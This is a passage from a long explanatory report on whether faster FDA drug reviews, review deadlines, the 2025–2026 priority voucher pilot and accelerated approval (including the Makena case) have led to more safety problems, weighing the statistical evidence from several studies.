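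The authors then looked at safety in 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. They adjusted for the disease, the year, whether the drug had priority status, how many drugs already treated the disease and how much experience the company had. Near-deadline drugs had 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal and 3.3 times the odds of a new boxed warning. The standard errors imply confidence intervals of roughly 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals and 1.2 to 9 for warnings, so only the warning estimate was more precise than in the first study. Near-deadline drugs also had more safety alerts from the FDA and manufacturers.

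They suspect that much of the damage occurs at the end of the process, when reviewers settle the label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about having too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors warned of a rush to finalise labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers than drugs reviewed without deadlines. It is less clear whether drugs approved near the deadline were especially likely to miss this step, because the result was statistically significant in only one of two models. If the problem lies in the labels, the FDA could have been right to approve these drugs and still have exposed patients to avoidable harm.

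Nine years after the first study, FDA officials published a rebuttal, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues, 2017). They used an internal database of 219 drugs that companies had submitted from late November 1997 onwards and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings. Neither the size of the clinical trials nor the timing of approval relative to the deadline predicted these events. They concluded that reviewers could not have foreseen the problems and so might not have been able to avoid them.

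The rebuttal uses complete agency records and a long follow-up, but with only 11 withdrawals, it could easily have missed a real effect. It also excludes drugs submitted before November 1997, including three of the five near-deadline drugs on the FDA's own list of withdrawals (Baycol, Rezulin and Raxar). Deadlines may have done more damage in the first years of the act, before the agency had adjusted to them. In that case, both results would be correct for their own periods.

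Schick and colleagues found that priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely as standard ones to receive a new boxed warning. However, priority drugs treat more serious conditions, for which doctors accept more risk, as Mezher (2017) notes in *FDA Officials*. This selection effect makes it hard to judge the safety of short reviews by comparing the two groups.

Each side has mostly been defending its own work. Carpenter led both studies that found an effect, and the FDA economist Clark Nardinelli disputed the first in a letter and co-wrote the rebuttal. A 2017 study by a third team, Downing and colleagues, is therefore useful. The study, which the BMJ summarised, followed about 220 new medicines for a median of 11.7 years. Around a third had at least one new safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a boxed warning or an FDA safety communication. After adjustment, the 52 medicines approved within 60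 days of their deadline had 1.9 times as many events as the others (confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1).

Deadline pressure probably does affect drug safety, but the effect is likely to be closer to a doubling of safety events than to the five- or sevenfold increase in withdrawals that made the Harvard work famous. The increase in dangerous drugs is uncertain because most of these events are warnings, and doctors can often manage a risk once the label describes it.

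### Approvals before the holidays

Cohen, Gurun and Li's study looks instead at dates that no law or agreement sets. They collected approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea, going back to 1980. December accounts for 18.6% of them, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also cluster in the last ten days of each month. They rise in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

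Formal review goals can't easily explain this, because they run from the date of each application and differ between agencies: about 300 days for a standard drug in the United States, 210 in the European Union and 360 in Japan. A hidden annual quota at the FDA should instead produce a rush in September, when the agency's reporting year ends. Cohen and colleagues think that regulators are finishing pending work before a break.

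They then compared adverse event reports for drugs approved at different times of year. Among drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, those approved in December had about 20% more reports, in both American and European data. Drugs approved at the end of a month also had more. Drugs approved just before Thanksgiving had more only in the United States, which fits the explanation well. Drugs approved before Lunar New Year didn't have more reports in America or Europe, and the researchers had no adverse event data from Asia, where the rush took place.

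Cohen and colleagues found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, either in their chemistry or in the biological target they act on. This is evidence against the objection that December drugs were riskier to begin with, which might happen if agencies saved their hardest cases for the end of the year or companies timed risky applications to arrive when reviewers were busy. The effect also remained after adjusting for priority status and for how widely Americans used each drug.

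As their best check, they used application dates to work out when each American drug would have been due for approval if the FDA had kept exactly to its goals. Drugs due in December had no more adverse events than others, but drugs actually approved in December had more, so companies' timing of applications is unlikely to be the cause. The excess was also larger in years when more of the approvals fell in December. When December's share of the year's approvals rose by nine percentage points, reports per December drug rose by about 10%.

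The study may instead understate the gap, because a drug approved in December has had less time on the market than one approved in January of the same year and so should have slightly fewer reports.

The evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. With full controls, the American estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 50% more reports. The European estimate is firmer. A report also records only a suspicion that a drug caused harm, and doctors and patients don't report most suspected harms.

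This uncertainty carries over into the study's estimate that hurried approvals cost between 1,400 and 9,000 lives a year in the United States and Europe. The lower figure comes from a short calculation:

77 December drugs × 1,200 reports per drug × 20% ≈ 18,500 extra reports

About 7.6% of American reports involve a death, which gives roughly 1,400 deaths. This calculation assumes that the drug caused the death in every such report, and that rushed review caused the whole 20% gap between December drugs and others. The true number could be higher because reporting is so incomplete, but if the real gap were 5%, the same method would give 350. The estimate suggests that the problem could be large, but the number itself seems too uncertain to rely on.

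Cohen and colleagues say the effect on public welfare is unclear. They could not measure how many patients the December drugs helped. If regulators are normally too cautious, the December rush might bring their standard closer to the right one, despite the extra adverse events. But the researchers point out that even a regulator that was too cautious all year would have no reason to relax its standards only before Christmas.

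### What happened as reviews got faster

*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) made a simpler comparison, between drugs approved before the 1992 act and drugs approved after it, with up to 16 years of follow-up. Of every 100 drugs approved before the act, 21.2 later left the market or received a new boxed warning, compared with 26.7 of every 100 approved after it. The researchers said they could not establish that the act caused the increase.

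Like Lexchin's Canadian withdrawal rate, the increase is hard to interpret because detection and the regulator's readiness to act could both have changed over those years. The drugs changed too. An earlier paper that Nardinelli also co-authored, Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues' *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (2006), compared only boxed warnings and found no significant difference between the two periods.

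*The risk we bear* (Olson, 2008) improved on this by measuring how quickly each drug was reviewed. It covers 310 drugs approved between 1990 and 2001, which drew 96,751 reports of serious reactions in their first two years on the market. It adjusts for how many people used each drug, their age, sex and health, whether the drug was novel, whether it already carried a boxed warning and whether another country had approved it first. A review ten months shorter was associated with 12% more reported serious reactions and 11% more reported deaths from them, according to *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary by AHRQ, the federal health-research agency that helped to fund the work. Once Olson accounted for speed, the user fees themselves showed little association with harm, which counts against the suspicion that taking the industry's money made the FDA lenient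 in some other way.

Olson's result is the best evidence that short reviews are dangerous in themselves, but the same selection effect could explain it, because the FDA speeds up reviews of the drugs that the sickest patients need. Olson's adjustments reduce this problem, but they can't account for everything a reviewer knew about a drug. The troubled applications that take years bias the estimate in the opposite direction, so it is unclear whether the estimate is too high or too low.

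A 12% rise in reported reactions does not by itself show that patients were worse off. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, an economic study of the act, valued the gains to companies and consumers at $18 billion to $31 billion. Olson also says the extra risk has to be weighed against the drugs' benefits.

### Short reviews or fixed dates?

Downing and colleagues found that medicines the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others, after adjustment, even though approval near a deadline nearly doubled the number. By these estimates, a medicine with both features, such as a priority drug approved on the last day of its six months, would have had slightly fewer events than one with neither (1.9 × 0.46 ≈ 0.87). Selection must explain some of the lower rate among fast reviews, since an application with clear results is quick to read. But the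 finding is difficult to reconcile with the view that six months is simply too short, because if short reviews were the main cause of harm, the drugs reviewed fastest should have the worst records.

The December pattern suggests the same thing, because it appears across agencies with very different time limits. Pressure to decide by a certain date seems to do more harm than a short review, although the evidence is only suggestive and Olson's result is evidence against it.

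If the FDA had 14 months instead of 10, Carpenter and Grimmer's reasoning implies that doubtful approvals would gather in month 14, the new final month. There would probably be fewer of them, since reviewers would have settled more cases by then, but all other patients would wait longer for new drugs.

The alternative is to make the deadline less strict for the hardest cases. Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting each month's approvals to twice the monthly average for the previous 11 months, or holding drugs approved just before a holiday for a final check in early January. A few weeks' delay would do little harm in most cases. The second idea seems better, because a monthly limit would put new pressure on reviewers to decide which drugs to hold back after finishing their reviews.

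The FDA already has some slack. Its goal covers only 90% of applications, and in early 2008 the head of new-drug reviews authorised managers to miss a deadline if they needed to, as KFF Health News reported. Under later versions of the act, novel drugs also get a two-month filing period before the clock starts, so the goals are 12 and eight months from receipt, according to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*. Under the FDA's commitments to the industry, the agency can add three months once in each round of review if the company submits a major amendment. Without new material from the company, reviewers who have doubts about the material they already have must either miss the goal or reject the drug.

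The FDA met all 12 of its review goals for fiscal 2022 applications, but then began to miss more dates. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* describes a swell of missed dates in 2024, when the median review time for novel drugs was 11.7 months. If fixed deadlines make approvals less safe, drugs approved after a missed date might turn out safer than those approved just before the deadline, though researchers would have to account for troubled applications among the late approvals. In Downing's sample, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, so the 2024 approvals are unlikely to be a useful test before about 2028.

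## Can drug review be made faster without losing safety?

Under the break-even rule, early release does harm only by letting through bad products that a longer wait would have caught. If the FDA does the same checks in less time, no such products get through, and patients get useful drugs earlier with no loss of safety. But it is hard to know whether the checks stayed the same.

### Where the months can be saved

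The simplest way to save time is to hire more reviewers, so that applications spend less time waiting to be read. In the 1980s the FDA was short of money and reviews took two to three years on average, according to FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr.’s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed* (2026). User fees later shortened reviews by paying for more staff.

The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues made the earlier estimate of what companies and consumers gained from the user fee act. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) lists the Philipson team's 2008 paper among the studies that found no evidence linking shorter reviews to more adverse events. Olson did find a link, so the effect on safety is still disputed, partly because the act both added staff and set deadlines. Extra staff shorten the queue without reducing the time reviewers spend on each application,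 while deadlines can reduce that time, and a study of the whole act measures their combined effect.

The review is also a small part of the wait. In Chandra and colleagues' sample of new drugs, the FDA took 258 days on average to approve an application, but companies took about four years from starting their last phase of trials to submitting the application. Early advice on designing those trials could therefore save more time than any change to the review.

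Another method is rolling review, in which a company submits parts of its application as it completes them. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers need two months for the manufacturing data and then four for the clinical results. If everything arrives together, they decide six months later. If the manufacturing data arrive two months early, they decide four months after the clinical results arrive, having still done six months of work. But rolling review can't shorten the work on whatever arrives last, which is usually the final trial results and therefore much of the evidence on safety.

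Finally, some of the delay is idle time, such as the gap between the end of a trial and the submission of the application. Other periods only look idle. For example, the FDA has 60 days after submission to check that an application is complete enough to review, and skipping that check would save time by removing a safeguard.

### Advice before the final trials

In 2012 Congress created the breakthrough therapy designation for drugs that treat serious conditions and, in early clinical trials, look substantially better than existing treatments. A company developing such a drug gets intensive advice from the FDA, including its most senior drug officials, on matters such as which patients to enrol, what to measure and what to compare the drug with. The company can also ask for rolling review. The legal standard for approval doesn't change.

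*Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2026), the main evaluation, found that the designation shortened clinical development by 23% and had no effect on the safety of the drugs. In the working paper, the analysis started with 396 new drugs approved between 2006 and 2018, of which 60 had the designation. A direct comparison would be misleading because 57% of the designated drugs treated cancer, compared with 29% of the others.

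So they looked for drugs submitted before the programme began that would probably have qualified for it. They matched on the type of molecule, the disease area, the kind of company, any boxed warning at approval and the use of other fast-track programmes. This gave 23 earlier counterparts for the 60 designated drugs. They also matched the later drugs without the designation to earlier ones, to allow for trends that affected all drugs. The comparison, called difference-in-differences, is

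effect = (designated drugs − their earlier counterparts) − (other drugs − their earlier counterparts)

If trials were getting longer in both groups, the second bracket removes that trend. The method assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the programme.

The designation shortened the time from the start of the final phase of trials to submission by an estimated 23% (the coefficient on log time is −0.258, and *e*^(−0.258) is about 0.77). That is roughly 11 months, longer than the FDA's entire average review. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from 42% shorter to 2% longer. Measured from the start of the middle phase, the saving is about the same size, but the interval is narrower and excludes zero, running from 38% to 4% shorter. The designation had no clear effect on the length of the review.

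Some evidence suggests that the advice was responsible. An older programme, Fast Track, offers many of the same benefits without the intensive guidance, and its drugs did not move through trials any faster after 2012. Chandra and colleagues also report that inexperienced companies gained most, as we would expect if the FDA was teaching them something. This holds for the final phase, where their trials were about 40% shorter, but measured from the middle phase, the estimated reduction is larger for experienced companies (37% against 25%), so the comparison between companies is weak evidence.

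### Did safety really stay the same?

In the raw data, designated drugs had more than four times as many adverse event reports per prescription as other drugs in their first six months. After matching and adjustment, Chandra and colleagues estimate that the programme lowered the rate by about 7%, with a 95% interval from a 71% decrease to a 193% increase. They say they can rule out an increase of more than 20% a month, which compounds to about a threefold rise over six months. At three and four months, the central estimate is more than double the expected rate, although chance could easily explain that too. So although the study did not detect a rise in harm, it could have missed a large one.

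Six months is also a short time to look for safety problems. Chandra and colleagues chose it because the FDA often approves further uses for a drug after that, which makes it hard to know which use caused a reaction. But in Downing and colleagues' study, the first safety event typically took years to appear. Chandra and colleagues also divided adverse event reports by prescriptions, which corrects for how widely people use a drug but not for how readily they report problems with it.

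Final-phase trials of designated drugs were 45 percentage points less likely to be double-blind (neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug). They were also 16 percentage points less likely to assign patients to treatments at random, though this estimate is less certain. The number of patients did not change noticeably. Some of the 23% may therefore have come from collecting weaker evidence. Without a randomised comparison, it is harder to tell whether the drug or the disease made a patient worse.

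Chandra and colleagues defend the simpler designs. About 40% of cancer trials fail to recruit as many patients as planned, and people may be more willing to join a trial if they are sure to get the new drug. A control group also adds little when tumours that almost never shrink on their own do shrink. These are good reasons to use simpler designs for some drugs, and the FDA accepts such trials for serious diseases whether or not a drug has the designation. But they support the claim that the evidence was sufficient, not that it was the same.

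One of the four researchers, Kathleen Miller, works for the FDA, so the agency was in effect evaluating its own programme. The methods are open enough for others to check, and the paper reports the standard errors that limit its conclusion. Still, a replication by a team outside the agency, with several years of follow-up, would be more useful than another analysis of the first six months.

The programme may also have had drawbacks that no comparison of new drugs could reveal. Congress gave the FDA no extra money for it, and Chandra and colleagues suggest that senior officials took time from other work, which may have included generic drugs, manufacturing problems and the studies that companies owe the agency after approval. If officials spent less time on those studies, problems with drugs already on sale could take longer to correct.

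### The National Priority Voucher

In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a much more ambitious scheme. The *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* sets a target of one to two months for a review, compared with six months or more under older programmes. To qualify, a product must serve one of five national priorities. Three are responding to a public health crisis, offering a breakthrough treatment and meeting a large unmet need. The other two, moving production to the United States and making medicines more affordable, have nothing to do with how well a drug works.

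The scheme relies mostly on rolling review and less idle time. According to BioSpace's *Makary Doubles Down on Push To ‘Modernize’ FDA, Eyes Speedier Reviews*, companies may submit manufacturing data before their clinical results are ready, and a team reviews the application in a one-day meeting instead of sending it round several offices. Reviewers then discuss their recommendation with a council of senior officials. The FDA says that its usual standards apply and that its relevant centre makes the decision.

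Staff familiar with the process gave the Associated Press a different account, saying that senior leaders voted on approvals and the scientists who had reviewed the data did not (Perrone, 2026, *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*). The head of the drug centre at the time declined to sign approvals because of doubts about the scheme's legality. A fifth of the centre's staff had left over the previous year, so the FDA was attempting its fastest reviews while losing reviewers, whereas in the 1990s it had sped up reviews while adding them.

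McGovern (2026) reports in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs by November 2026. The approvals include a gene therapy for inherited deafness, a weight-loss pill and a cholesterol pill.

### How fast were the reviews?

In April 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told Congress that two cancer approvals were the fastest in history, at 45 days (44 by the FDA's count) and 55 days, compared with 310 days for the next best. The 310 days was actually the average for new-drug applications in 2025. *RFK Jr.’s Muddled Claims on Drug Approval Speed* also points out that officials had started counting when the FDA accepted the application for review, up to 60 days after the company submitted it:

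| Drug | What the FDA approved | Days from acceptance | Days from submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zongertinib | Wider use of a lung cancer drug already on sale | 44 | 104 |
| Tec-Dara | New combination of two myeloma drugs already on sale | 55 | 90 |
| Orforglipron | New weight-loss pill | 50 | 71 |

In 1996 the FDA approved the HIV drug Crixivan 42 days after submission, and in 2001 it approved the leukaemia drug Gleevec in 72.

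Most of the early products were also easy to review. Five of the first seven approvals were for drugs that the FDA had approved before in some form, including a decades-old antibiotic. Staff told the Associated Press that they had deliberately nominated drugs they could vet quickly. This selection was sensible for a pilot, but it makes the scheme look faster than it would be for a typical new drug. One voucher can hardly have sped up the review, since the FDA announced it on 5 May 2026 and approved the drug three days later.

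Some of the time saving was real. Orforglipron was a new molecule, and it was approved 71 days after submission, far faster than the average of about a year, although doctors have two decades of experience with related drugs. According to the Reuters report that McGovern summarises, the voucher brought approval forward by eight months or more for several products. However, part of the work had moved to before submission, and neither way of counting includes it.

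### Did the safety checks hold?

Reuters reported in January 2026, based on internal documents, that reviewers had delayed decisions on two of the drugs because of doubts about safety or effectiveness. One was Tzield, a diabetes drug already on sale, which Sanofi wanted to offer to new patients. The FDA had planned to decide by 21 November 2025 but delayed by more than a month because of reports of serious reactions, including a seizure, a blood clot and a death that it judged to be related to treatment.

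The other was bitopertin, for a rare disease that makes sunlight painful. Reviewers questioned whether the trials had measured its benefit properly and whether people might abuse the drug. In February the FDA rejected it, about four months after its maker received a voucher, according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*.

Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reuters that the delays were a very good sign, and for these two drugs she seems right. Staff could miss the one-to-two-month target, and they did when they found a problem. Unlike the user-fee goals, the target had no budget tied to it.

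The review of orforglipron is less reassuring. Eli Lilly, its maker, wanted the 60-day completeness check cut to one week and settled for two weeks. Perrone reports that important data on the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing, and that when reviewers objected, a senior official told them they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The account comes from one anonymous person, and missing paperwork doesn't necessarily mean the drug is unsafe. If the account is accurate, though, the FDA saved some of the time by weakening a check.

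Reviewing one drug faster can also delay others. CSPI (2026), a comment by the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, cites news reports that the FDA's dermatology division had to work only on bitopertin. Counts of the scheme's effects won't include the patients who wait longer as a result.

### The argument over the scheme

Makary argued that the FDA should treat other diseases with the urgency it once brought to AIDS (RAPS, *Makary stresses urgency to approve new treatments quickly*). A few months may be most of the time a patient with advanced cancer has left. Tec-Dara cut deaths from all causes by 54% in its final trial, so delay would have led to more deaths. Supporters also point to bitopertin's rejection as proof that a voucher doesn't guarantee approval.

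Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs from 2018 to 2025, replied that companies spend seven to 12 years developing a drug and can reasonably wait some months for a thorough review. He called the two-month target almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to Eglovitch (2026), in *DIA*. He praised the FDA's real-time oncology review, a form of rolling review that has let cancer reviewers see trial data early since 2018, but thought it would not suit every kind of drug. He disagrees with Makary mainly about setting a very short target before knowing what the application contains.

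The choice of drugs drew even more criticism. The White House repeatedly paired price deals with vouchers for the companies involved, and by CSPI's count, 10 of the 22 vouchers went to companies with such deals. CSPI found no stated reason for 13 of the awards. In April 2026 President Trump ordered the FDA to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and three companies had them six days later.

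Political selection means that the shortest reviews may go to drugs that need long ones, and that reviewers know their superiors want a particular answer. It doesn't in itself make a drug unsafe. CSPI cites a report that Sanofi asked to take Tzield out of the scheme because a political appointee had interfered in its review. Sanofi seems to have preferred a slower decision that doctors would trust.

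The FDA held a public hearing on its Commissioner's National Priority Voucher pilot on 4 June 2026, a year after announcing the program. According to the consultancy Real Chemistry, most of the 17 speakers supported faster access in principle, and most asked for a pause while the agency wrote formal rules. Schiller (2026), in *Comments on the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Pilot Program*, asked for clear rules on how the FDA selects and evaluates products.

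By then Makary had resigned, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since he left in May. Later in June, Eglovitch reported that the agency had disbanded the review council. On 12 November Reuters reported that the agency had shelved the scheme, but the health department denied this and said the pilot was continuing. McGovern notes that career scientists now set the timetable for the nine remaining drugs. The scheme's future may depend on the next commissioner, and the White House withdrew its nominee on 18 November (Gardner, 2026, *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton*).

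### What safety data would show

The first voucher approval is only a year old, and it was for the old antibiotic. Twelve drugs are also too few to compare by counting warnings and withdrawals. In Downing's study, about a third of new medicines eventually had a safety event, and half of those had it within 4.2 years. At that rate, we should expect two of the 12 voucher drugs to have one by about 2030. If the vouchers doubled the risk, we should expect four, but four or more of 12 ordinary drugs would have one by chance about one time in eight. The comparison would be harder still because so many of the voucher drugs were already familiar.

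We would learn more by using insurance records to compare how often people taking orforglipron, for example, and similar people taking older weight-loss drugs go to hospital with serious problems. Because obesity is so common, a rare reaction to the pill might show up quickly, but many people could be taking it by then.

Even a bad result would not show whether speed was to blame. To find out, researchers would need the FDA's internal records: when each part of an application arrived, how many hours reviewers spent on it, which checks they shortened and what objections their superiors overruled. If a hazard emerged later, researchers could check whether the application had contained signs of it that a slower review would have caught.

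A future version of the scheme could make it much easier to test whether faster review affects safety. If more drugs qualified than the FDA could review quickly, it could choose among them by lottery and publish the list of those that missed out. Apart from the speed of review, the two groups would then differ only by chance, so comparing their safety records would become a fair test as the number of drugs grew.

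## What happens when products are approved on less evidence?

Under the voucher scheme, FDA reviewers tried to assess a full application faster. Accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, instead lets a company sell a drug before showing that it helps patients live longer or feel better. The drug can go on sale years earlier, but the regulator knows less about it at that point.

### A surrogate endpoint now, a confirmatory trial later

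Accelerated approval is for serious diseases that lack good treatments. The company runs a trial that measures a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage. If the FDA thinks the result is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, it approves the drug on condition that the company runs a confirmatory trial. If that trial succeeds, the FDA grants regular approval. If it fails, or the company never finishes it, the FDA may withdraw approval for that use, but the drug can stay on sale for other uses.

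Congress authorised the programme in response to the HIV crisis. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* (Omae, Onishi and colleagues, 2022) counts 57 approvals outside cancer up to 2018, 23 of them for HIV drugs. Most accelerated approvals are now for cancer drugs. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers 167 cancer uses approved between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024 the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. The programme gave patients early access to some very good drugs, including pembrolizumab for melanoma and lung cancer.

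About three-quarters of the decided cases ended in regular approval, but that is a generous measure of success because many confirmatory trials also rely on surrogate endpoints. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than a third of new cancer drugs approved between 2006 and 2023 had evidence that patients lived longer. Accelerated approvals made up 29% of cancer approvals in that period, so they cannot account for most of the drugs without such evidence.

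Trials of surrogate endpoints can be small, which limits what they reveal about safety. The European Union has a similar route called conditional approval. In *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval of new medicines*, Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026) found that a median of 487 people had taken a drug before conditional approval, compared with 1,349 before standard approval. If nobody in a trial population had a particular reaction, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its risk at about one in 160 for 487 people and one in 450 for 1,349.

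Many of these trials are also single-arm, meaning every patient gets the drug and there is no control group. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) counted 230 accelerated approvals for cancer in the United States, 161 of them based on single-arm trials. Just over half of those 161 involved fewer than 100 patients.

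### Makena's 12 years on the market

Makena was an injection of a synthetic hormone for pregnant women who had already given birth prematurely. The FDA approved it after a small study suggested that it made another premature birth less likely. The confirmatory trial was designed to include 1,740 women. It compared Makena with a placebo and also looked at the babies' health.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
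| November 2009 | The confirmatory trial begins |
| February 2011 | The FDA grants accelerated approval |
| October 2018 | The last patient makes her final trial visit |
| March 2019 | The maker, Amag, announces that the drug did no better than the placebo |
| October 2019 | The FDA's outside advisers vote 9–7 for withdrawal |
| October 2020 | The FDA proposes withdrawal |
| October 2022 | After a hearing, the advisers vote 14–1 for withdrawal |
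| April 2023 | The FDA withdraws approval |

Correction took just over four years if we count the failed trial as the first sign of trouble. But that sign took eight years to appear, so *D* in the break-even rule was about 12 years, compared with roughly seven for the withdrawn drugs that Onakpoya and colleagues studied.

Early approval seems to have slowed the trial that could show whether Makena worked. Amag said that the drug's availability had made it harder to recruit high-risk American patients, according to Pink Sheet's *AMAG’s Makena*. This is plausible, because a woman whose doctor can prescribe the drug has little reason to risk getting a placebo. The delay counts against the argument, made by advocates of early release, that regulators learn from real use.

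RAPS reports that Amag earned more than $1 billion from Makena while the trial was running. That revenue gave the company the means and a reason to resist after the trial failed. Covis, which then took over Amag, disputed the FDA's proposal and asked for a hearing. It wanted to keep selling the drug for a narrower group of women while it ran another trial, according to BioPharma Dive.

The case against Makena was mainly that it didn't work. Women who took it risked side effects including blood clots, depression and allergic reactions, and Fortune (2023) reports that FDA staff saw no reason to accept those risks without a confirmed benefit. The harm was somewhat limited because Makena didn't displace a better drug. *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) reports that, according to the FDA's commissioner, researchers had not yet found any treatment shown to prevent premature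 birth.

Makena is an extreme case. It was the first drug with accelerated approval that the FDA formally forced off the market, because other companies had withdrawn their drugs once the agency made its intentions clear. The FDA revoked approval of Avastin for breast cancer in 2011, about three years after granting it. For the withdrawn cancer uses in Tibau and colleagues' study, the median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years.

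The record outside cancer is worse. Nine confirmatory trials in Omae and colleagues' sample failed, but by January 2022 they had led to only one withdrawal, more than 11 years after approval. Three of the drugs involved won regular approval because other trials showed that they worked, so not every failed trial should end in withdrawal.

### What the 2022 reform changed

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and simplified the procedure for withdrawing approval. BioCentury (2023) links the new power over trials to cases such as Makena.

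There is some evidence that starting confirmatory trials earlier would lead to faster withdrawals. Among the 31 withdrawn cancer uses, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at approval and 7.3 years when it was not. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were so few withdrawals. Companies that start trials promptly may also be quicker to accept the results, which could explain part of the gap.

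However, Makena's confirmatory trial had been running for 15 months when the FDA approved the drug, so the new requirement would have made no difference. Waiting until most of the women had enrolled would have helped more, as some of the FDA's advisers seem to have concluded. But patients would then wait longer for drugs that work, and a slow-recruiting trial could use up most of the time that accelerated approval is supposed to save. The simpler withdrawal procedure addresses the four years that Makena stayed on the market after the trial failed, and it doesn't delay any useful drug.

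The FDA could also be more selective. Tibau and colleagues graded the original trials on a scale of clinical benefit that European cancer doctors use, and two-thirds received a low grade. Uses whose trials received a low grade had 4.6 times the odds of later withdrawal (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 14.3). The FDA had the same trial results when it approved the drugs, so it could have predicted some of the failures. Rejecting the weakest candidates would lower *p* in the break-even rule without slowing the promising ones.

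### Do these drugs have more safety problems?

The study by Downing and colleagues that linked approvals near the deadline to more safety events also found that, after adjustment, drugs with accelerated approval had 2.2 times as many events as others (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.21). Quickly reviewed drugs had fewer events in the same analysis, so approving a drug on less evidence seems riskier than reviewing the evidence quickly, although the FDA chooses different drugs for accelerated approval and for quick review. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, and the rest were split about evenly between boxed warnings and safety communications.

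A second study that year, by Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim, counted every safety-related change to drug labels. Drugs approved through the FDA's faster routes averaged 0.94 changes per year, compared with 0.68 for other drugs, or about one extra change per drug every four years. Changes to the most serious sections, boxed warnings and the lists of patients who should not take the drug, were 48% more frequent for the faster-approved drugs (confidence interval 7% to 106%). Fewer than 5% of the changes to boxed warnings described a reduced risk.

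Their comparison combines shorter reviews with weaker evidence, so it can't separate their effects. It also treats very different label changes alike. According to Brennan (2017) in *Expedited Approval Pathways Associated With Increased Safety-Related Label Changes, Study Finds*, the researchers acknowledged that adding a heart risk to a label that already mentions heart problems may matter less than adding a new psychiatric risk.

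More label changes could be good news if they mean that the FDA watches these drugs more closely. Doshi (2017), in *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals*, doubts this explanation because most of the drugs had priority review, which doesn't require extra monitoring. That is true of priority review, but accelerated approval does require another trial, and a drug that researchers keep studying is likely to acquire more warnings than an equally dangerous drug that they stop studying.

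In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026) followed 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. By April 2025, the FDA had taken some safety action on 36 of them (69%), with a median of 2.2 years from approval to the first action. It acted on 12 of the 13 drugs whose confirmatory studies had to include safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. Drugs with separate safety requirements also had safety actions more often, but that difference could easily be chance.

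The FDA may have asked for safety analyses because it already had doubts about those drugs, so the difference doesn't prove that looking harder finds more safety problems. Such doubts don't as easily explain why new warnings appeared on 26 of the 33 drugs that later won regular approval, but on only three of the 11 that companies or the FDA later withdrew. The successful drugs probably got more warnings because more patients took them for longer.

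Mooghali and colleagues had no comparison group of cancer drugs with regular approval. Their 69% figure also includes ordinary additions to the warnings section, which Downing and colleagues did not count. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23%) had a boxed warning, a safety communication or a safety withdrawal. Downing's figure for all kinds of new drugs was 32%, over a longer follow-up. The two samples are too different for a fair comparison, but Mooghali's study gives no reason to think that accelerated cancer drugs are unusually dangerous.

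### Thin safety data under regular approval

Regular approval also leaves a lot to learn about safety. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics*, took 99 randomised cancer trials that had supported FDA approvals and compared the results available at approval with later results from the same patients. For each trial they calculated the odds of a severe adverse event on the new drug, divided by the odds in the control group, at both times. The change is

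ratio = later odds ratio / odds ratio at approval

A ratio above 1 means that the new drug looks more toxic, relative to the control treatment, than it did at approval. The average ratio was 1.095 (confidence interval 1.038 to 1.156), and 78 of 103 comparisons were above 1. If 40 of every 100 control patients had a severe event, about 42 of every 100 patients on the new drug would have one at the average odds ratio at approval, 1.09. Raising that odds ratio by 9.5% would increase the number to about 44.

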